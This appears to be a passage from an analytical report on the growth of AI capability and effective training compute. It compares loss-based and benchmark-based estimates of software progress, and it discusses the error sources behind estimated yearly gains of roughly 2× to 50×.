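A backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR found Anthropic's acceleration less clear, so it may not need a special explanation, but something may have helped both companies. Many people credit AI coding agents with speeding up research. More compute is another obvious candidate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the recent acceleration in Anthropic's capability scores (AECI). That finding isn't about loss, and dprkay thinks it may rule out only a change in compute's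 growth rate, not a single jump to a larger model.

Part of the acceleration could also come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Ord also notes that developers have been training recent models on more code, which would lower loss on code faster than on other text. Ivanov's results for open-weight models were nearly the same whether loss was measured on code or on web text, which suggests that this effect is small for those models.

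Another possible problem is that OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a newer one from GPT-4o onward, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the newer tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have about 5% more loss per token, which would raise GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.96. This increase is about eight times as large as the recorded improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so an uncorrected change could hide real progress in those years. It wouldn't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

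### Why capability scores didn't speed up at the same time

METR looked for a similar acceleration in the ECI and in its own METR Capability Index (MCI) and found no break in either around February 2026. This is puzzling, because better base models should make better finished models.

The ECI did speed up earlier, when reasoning models arrived in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of a blogger's posts from 2024 to 2026, attributes that speedup to OpenAI's models and notes that the slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. If so, two companies went through the same kind of acceleration at different times, rather than the whole industry accelerating twice.

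METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a note on December 5. Models differ in both their base-model loss and how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Models can use many tokens on the ECI and MCI, so getting better at using them can raise scores even when loss hardly changes. Kinniment and colleagues think the relative contribution of these two factors to OpenAI's progress has shifted over time. In the simplest version of their explanation, better use of tokens drove progress in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining drove it in 2026.

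This fits the GPT-4o, o1 and o3 figures very well. It fits 2026 less well, because for the scores to show no break, gains from better use of tokens would have to slow by about as much as gains from pretraining sped up. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports. Measuring each model at several fixed token budgets would test it. If pretraining became the main source of gains in 2026, scores with very little reasoning should have risen faster that year.

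The indices may also hide an acceleration. dprkay points out that developers build new benchmarks around what current models can do, and laboratories train models in response to benchmarks, which might tend to produce straight lines. The scores are also noisy. When dprkay redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores, the data fitted a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR prefers a steady trend with a larger change in slope. With so few models, it's hard to tell which of the two explanations is right.

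### Loss-based and benchmark-based estimates of software progress

These figures help explain why the central estimate was about 3× a year in the loss study by Ho and colleagues and about 6× in the benchmark study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The loss study couldn't count post-training, while the benchmark study counted it along with everything else that raises scores. If half of the progress in capability scores comes from outside pretraining, as in Ivanov's data, a benchmark-based estimate could easily be much larger than a loss-based one. An even split would turn 3× into 9×, since the gains multiply.

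The studies also cover different years. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023, and the Rosetta Stone paper used models from 2023 onward. The choice of years can matter a lot, even within one company. On OpenAI's curve, someone who compared only GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 would find almost no pretraining progress over nearly three years, while someone who started in February 2026 would find very rapid progress.

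Targeted training data can affect both measures. Practice questions raise benchmark scores, and more code in pretraining lowers loss on OpenAI's test text. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks for this reason, although this made the results noisier. Composite indices combine many tests, so they are less affected by data targeted at any one test, whereas OpenAI's published loss comes from one small sample of one kind of text.

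Loss can also rise for reasons that hardly affect the finished model. Kaplan mentions changes to how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, additional training objectives, and test text in a format the model isn't used to. A company could make such a change because it helps later reinforcement learning, and loss would then rise even though benchmark scores might improve.

AECI scores aren't perfectly comparable between companies either. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in their public ones, which probably favors Claude. This could explain part of Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra. On Epoch AI's public index, Fable 5.2 scores 174, more than 5 points below its AECI score.

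Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs, and comparing models with similar compute would give a fairly direct measure of how much methods had improved. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP gives only an upper limit, so it can't be used to tell whether Fable 5.2 used more compute than Fable 5.1, or how much more.

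## Error sources and the range of effective-compute growth estimates

Central estimates of yearly software progress range from about 2× to 20×, and some of the intervals around them are much wider. The table includes a judgment that Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026 after reviewing many of the other estimates.

| Source | Stage of training | Method | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
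| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining | Small training experiments, extrapolated | 2.1–2.2× | None |
| Ho and colleagues, loss study | Pretraining | Formulas fitted to published loss | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | Mostly pretraining | Regression on MMLU-Pro scores | About 3.5× | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | Task length and compute | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) |
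| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | Slopes within Llama families | 6× | 1–50× (span of three 95% intervals) |
| Same paper | Mostly pretraining | One slope for all models | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× (95%) |
| Same paper | Mostly pretraining | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Same paper | Mostly pretraining | Matched scores | 10× | 2–400× (lowest and highest band) |
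| Scher, MIRI | Mostly pretraining | Matched scores | 16× | 2–30,000× (lowest and highest line) |
| Scher's overall guess | Mostly pretraining | Judgment | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Anthropic | Post-training | Informal estimate | 3× | None |
| Ho's overall guess | All training | Judgment | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The "Secret Sauce" study reports a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or 3.5× a year. Anthropic gives no reasoning for the figure in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

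### Which intervals are comparable

Ho and Scher both give 80% intervals for their guesses, but Ho is estimating software progress in general, while Scher is estimating how fast developers catch up with existing capabilities. Their intervals also look misleadingly narrow beside the 95% ones. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, Ho's 2–50× becomes about 0.9–120× at 95%, and Scher's 2–200× becomes about 0.6–680×.

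The 95% intervals don't all account for the same errors. The loss study tried many formulas. Whitfill and colleagues resampled the models and also varied the slope that converts task length into compute. The intervals in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" each assume one formula, and those for the Llama families also treat the slope as known. The matched-score ranges show the lowest and highest results, not confidence intervals, so adding more lines could only widen them.

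Similar central estimates don't always support one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three well-known figures of 3–4× a year mix model training with the price of running models. Even the training estimates aren't fully independent, because Scher, Whitfill and colleagues, and the Rosetta Stone researchers all used Epoch AI's compute estimates.

Ho doubts that so many approaches would point to rapid progress by coincidence, but is unsure about the exact rate. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho doesn't think their algorithms look different enough to explain that. Better data and methods that help more at larger scale could explain much of it, but Ho isn't convinced that they account for the full gain. Progress may also have been slower before the recent rise of post-training,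 in which case the current rate wouldn't hold for all six years.

### From capability growth to effective compute

Growth in effective compute follows directly from the rise in capability:

yearly growth in effective compute = exp(yearly rise in capability / k)

Here k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e. The Rosetta Stone paper finds that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, the average Llama slope, estimated effective-compute growth is exp(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26× a year. The last three columns show each total divided by a possible rate of growth in training compute, which leaves the part due to software.

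| Slope k | Growth in effective compute | Software, if compute grew 4× | If 5× | If 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 16× | 3.9× | 3.1× | 2.6× |
| 0.168 (average) | 26× | 6.6× | 5.3× | 4.4× |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 98× | 24× | 20× | 16× |

The central figure of 26× falls within the range of 24× to 30× obtained by multiplying software progress of 6× by compute growth of 4× to 5×. But Rosetta Stone had already subtracted the effect of compute to get its software estimate, so the agreement mainly shows that its numbers are consistent with each other. The figures would agree about as well with either of the other slopes.

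The paper's 95% interval for the yearly rise in capability is 0.45 to 0.67 units. At the average slope, this corresponds to effective-compute growth of 15× to 54× a year. The choice of years affects the estimate even more. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterward, equivalent to 8× and 60× respectively. Part of that difference could be noise, because the researchers' method for detecting acceleration gave false positives in an average of 38% of tests on simulated data with no acceleration.

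More recent data gives a similar total. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026). At the Llama slope of 9 to 11 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, effective compute has grown about 19× to 36× a year.

### How fast training compute is growing

According to the same update, training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. Using 5× instead of the 4.4× implied by the central Rosetta Stone figures lowers software's part of the 26× from 6× to 5.3×, a small change compared with the effect of the slope.

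Spending data supports growth in training compute of about 5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5× a year and that each dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, which multiply to 5.2×. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests growth of about 4× in 2026 in total compute at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which also includes compute for experiments and serving users.

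It's less clear that the largest training runs have kept to the trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown 5× a year since then, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026. Either growth has slowed or someone has trained a model that large without disclosing its compute.

Estimates of effective-compute growth range from 10× to 50× a year, depending on the inputs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5× for cheaper hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms to get 11×, then rounds down to a conservative 10×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 5× for training compute and 2–6× for algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to 10–30×. Combining the report's 5× for training compute with Ho's 10× for software would give 50×. Over three years, 10× a year compounds to 1,000×, and 50×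 a year to 125,000×.

### The slope k

The slope is the largest clearly measured source of error. Using LLaMA 3.1's slope instead of LLaMA 2's raises the estimated growth in effective compute from 16× to 98×. Changing the central slope by 10% in either direction gives 20× or 38× instead of 26×.

The regressions in the "Secret Sauce" study show the same sensitivity. Its 7.5-fold gain from shared progress comes from all 809 models, but the study also publishes fits to smaller groups. Converting their coefficients into compute gives:

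| Models in the fit | Rise in log-odds of a correct answer per tenfold compute | Gain from shared progress over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| The 61 of these with less compute | 1.10 | 1.7× |
| The 61 with more compute | 0.47 | 51× |

The 2.2× and 1.7× gains aren't statistically distinguishable from no progress. The 51× gain comes largely from the shallow slope. In the fit to all 809 models, the entire gain came between the first and second of the study's three periods, so 3.5× a year isn't a steady rate.

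### Guessed compute for closed models

Another source of error is guesswork about how much compute closed models used. Epoch AI's speculative estimates could be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. An error that large in the estimate for one of two models released two years apart would change the yearly growth rate by a factor of 5.6. Scher's median ranged from 13× to 70× depending on which compute estimates were included.

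GPT-4.5 shows how one guessed compute figure can distort a study. "Secret Sauce" uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the figure for Grok 4. After accounting for developer and date, its decomposition finds that GPT-4.5 used compute much less efficiently than Llama 2 70B, a gap of 1.3 points in log-odds. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, the overestimate would explain at least 0.7 of those points.

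Leaving out closed models also distorts the estimates. Scher had no good compute estimate for o1, which would have been the first model to reach Grok 3's level and may well have used less compute. The line for that level therefore starts at Grok 3, which makes the later fall in compute look steeper. The critic who debated the results with Scher expects that, in most cases, missing models make the fall look less steep.

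Random errors in compute estimates flatten the slope in a regression rather than cancelling out. If the models' true compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the estimates had random errors of half an order, the fitted slope would be 20% too low. With a true slope of 0.168, that error would raise the estimated growth in effective compute from 26× to 60×.

### Compute and date rise together

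Developers have increased compute fairly steadily, so regressions have trouble separating its effect from that of better methods. In the extreme case where every frontier model followed the 5× trend exactly, ln(compute) would rise by 1.61 a year. The yearly rise in capability would be:

0.55 = 1.61 × k + b

Here b is the capability gained each year from better software. The data are fit perfectly by k = 0.12 and b = 0.36, which implies a yearly software gain of 20×, but also by k = 0.34 and b = 0, which implies no software progress.

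Real data can separate the effect of compute from the effect of release date only because some models used unusually large or small amounts of compute for their date. Many of those models are unusual in other ways too. For example, they may be small models trained for a long time or distilled from larger ones. Adding more models that follow the main trend would improve the estimates only slowly. If date and log compute have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the slope is 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Slopes estimated within a single model family avoid this problem.

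### Unequal methods between laboratories

Whitfill's argument that progress could be overstated ninefold concerns the 2024 loss study, not the Rosetta Stone paper. The correction divides the logarithmic growth rate of data efficiency by nine, not the 2.8× multiplier itself, so growth of 2.8× a year becomes 12% a year.

The size and direction of the error depend on whether laboratories with better methods use more data than others or less. In a simplified version with only data and date, Whitfill's result is equivalent to:

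error in the yearly rate = −(true rate + yearly growth in ln(data)) × s / (1 + s)

The rates are logarithmic, and s measures how strongly better methods go with more data within a given year, calculated as the covariance between the two divided by the variance of ln(data) around its trend. If the true rate is 0.45 and data growth is 1, the estimated rate is 0.16 when s is 0.25 and 0.93 when s is −0.25. The overestimate is therefore larger than the underestimate.

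The same formula suggests that this bias can't easily explain the whole ninefold gap. For unequal methods alone to lower the exponent for data from the experimental 0.37 to the study's 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89. The true rate of progress, calculated from the study's fitted rate of 1.27, would then be negative if data grew by more than 17% a year. So some of the gap probably has another cause. Ho and colleagues point to the scale of the models in their dataset.

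Laboratories clearly differ, since the "Secret Sauce" study found developer advantages of 2.3-fold and 60.5-fold. In that study, developers of larger models also tended to use compute less efficiently, which would bias estimates of progress upward, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

The problem could affect almost any estimate from existing models. It matters less for the Llama slopes, because each family comes from one developer using essentially one recipe. The Rosetta Stone paper's pooled slope and its regression on compute and date don't hold developer and recipe constant in this way.

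### Missing post-training

Leaving out post-training can make an estimate too low or too high. The loss study leaves out the benefits of post-training, so it understates overall progress. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain from reasoning would add a factor of about 3.2 a year if it arrived over two years. Benchmark studies include at least some of the benefits but often leave out the compute used for post-training, which makes progress look faster than it is.

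Leaving out post-training compute is probably the smaller error so far. If post-training compute grew over two years from 1% of pretraining compute to 100%, total training compute would have grown about twice as much as pretraining compute alone, or an extra 1.4× a year. Correcting for this would reduce an estimate of 10× a year to about 7×.

Multiplying the 3× for pretraining by Anthropic's 3× for post-training gives 9×, close to Ho's guess. That's only weak support, since Anthropic's figure has no published basis and the two kinds of improvement may overlap.

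### Few models on each line

For an ordinary fitted line, the uncertainty in the yearly rate is roughly:

standard error = scatter / (standard deviation of release dates × √number of models)

If six models are evenly spaced over eight months and their scatter, meaning their typical distance from the fitted line, is a factor of two (about 0.3 orders of magnitude), the standard error of the growth rate is 0.54 orders of magnitude a year. One standard error then changes the rate by a factor of about 3.5. If the models spanned 28 months, the factor would be only 1.4.

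Matched-score lines are probably less certain than this, because underestimating one model's compute can create a false record. Taking the median across many lines reduces the error, but by less than it would if the lines were independent, since the same models often appear on several of them.

### Benchmarks and test settings

The choice of benchmarks matters less for composite scores than for single tests. "Rosetta Stone" refit its model 100 times, randomly dropping benchmarks each time, and capability rose by 0.43 to 0.64 units per year in 95% of the fits. At the average slope, that equals yearly growth of 13× to 45× in effective compute. In "Secret Sauce", the estimated gain from shared progress rose from 7.5× to 11× when MATH Level 5 replaced MMLU-Pro.

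Growth estimates can depend heavily on the score chosen for the comparison. Erdil found in *Algorithmic progress* that estimates for computer vision varied by about a factor of ten depending on whether the target was easy or difficult. Small scoring differences can also change which models meet a threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49.9 on the index that Scher used, so it missed the cutoff of 50, although the index's website rounded its score to 50. With reasoning switched off, the same model scored about 41.

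### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample of models to another if the formula is right. It can't be used to check whether the formula is right. A larger sample narrows the interval even when the formula has a built-in bias, so a narrower interval doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate estimate.

In the Rosetta Stone paper, for example, two methods applied to the same capability scores and compute estimates give 95% intervals that don't overlap. The fit with one slope for all models gives 1.1–6.5×, and the regression on compute and date gives 7–40×.

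One way to include this disagreement is to add two kinds of variance on a logarithmic scale:

total variance = average variance within each formula + variance between the formulas' estimates

Giving these two formulas equal weight produces a central estimate of about 7× and a rough 95% range of 0.9–63×. The disagreement between the formulas accounts for 83% of the variance. The equal weights are arbitrary, and both formulas could share an error, so even this wider range doesn't capture all the uncertainty.

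The loss study's interval widened for the same reason once the researchers included the variation between formulas.

### Which errors would more data shrink?

More data of the same kind would reduce the error from noisy benchmark scores and from having few models on each line. If developers disclosed their training compute, researchers could avoid most of the guesswork about closed models and estimate slopes from far more than three Llama families. Disclosing post-training compute would help in the same way.

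Including more models in a study wouldn't by itself reduce the bias from unequal methods. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Researchers could also look for an outside event that changed how much compute some laboratories used without changing their methods. A chip shortage that affected only some companies might work, although it could also limit their research.

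Other differences are matters of definition, which better data can't settle. Researchers have to decide whether to count a teacher model's compute, whether to include post-training and inference, whether to measure the rate of catching up or the rate at the frontier, and which developers to include. In the "Secret Sauce" study, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included.

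Better measurement of efficiency progress could improve forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's simulations, where AI speeds up its own research, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's rates mostly fall between 1.5× and 7.5× a year and describe the efficiency of running models, so Ho's wider range for training can't simply replace them.
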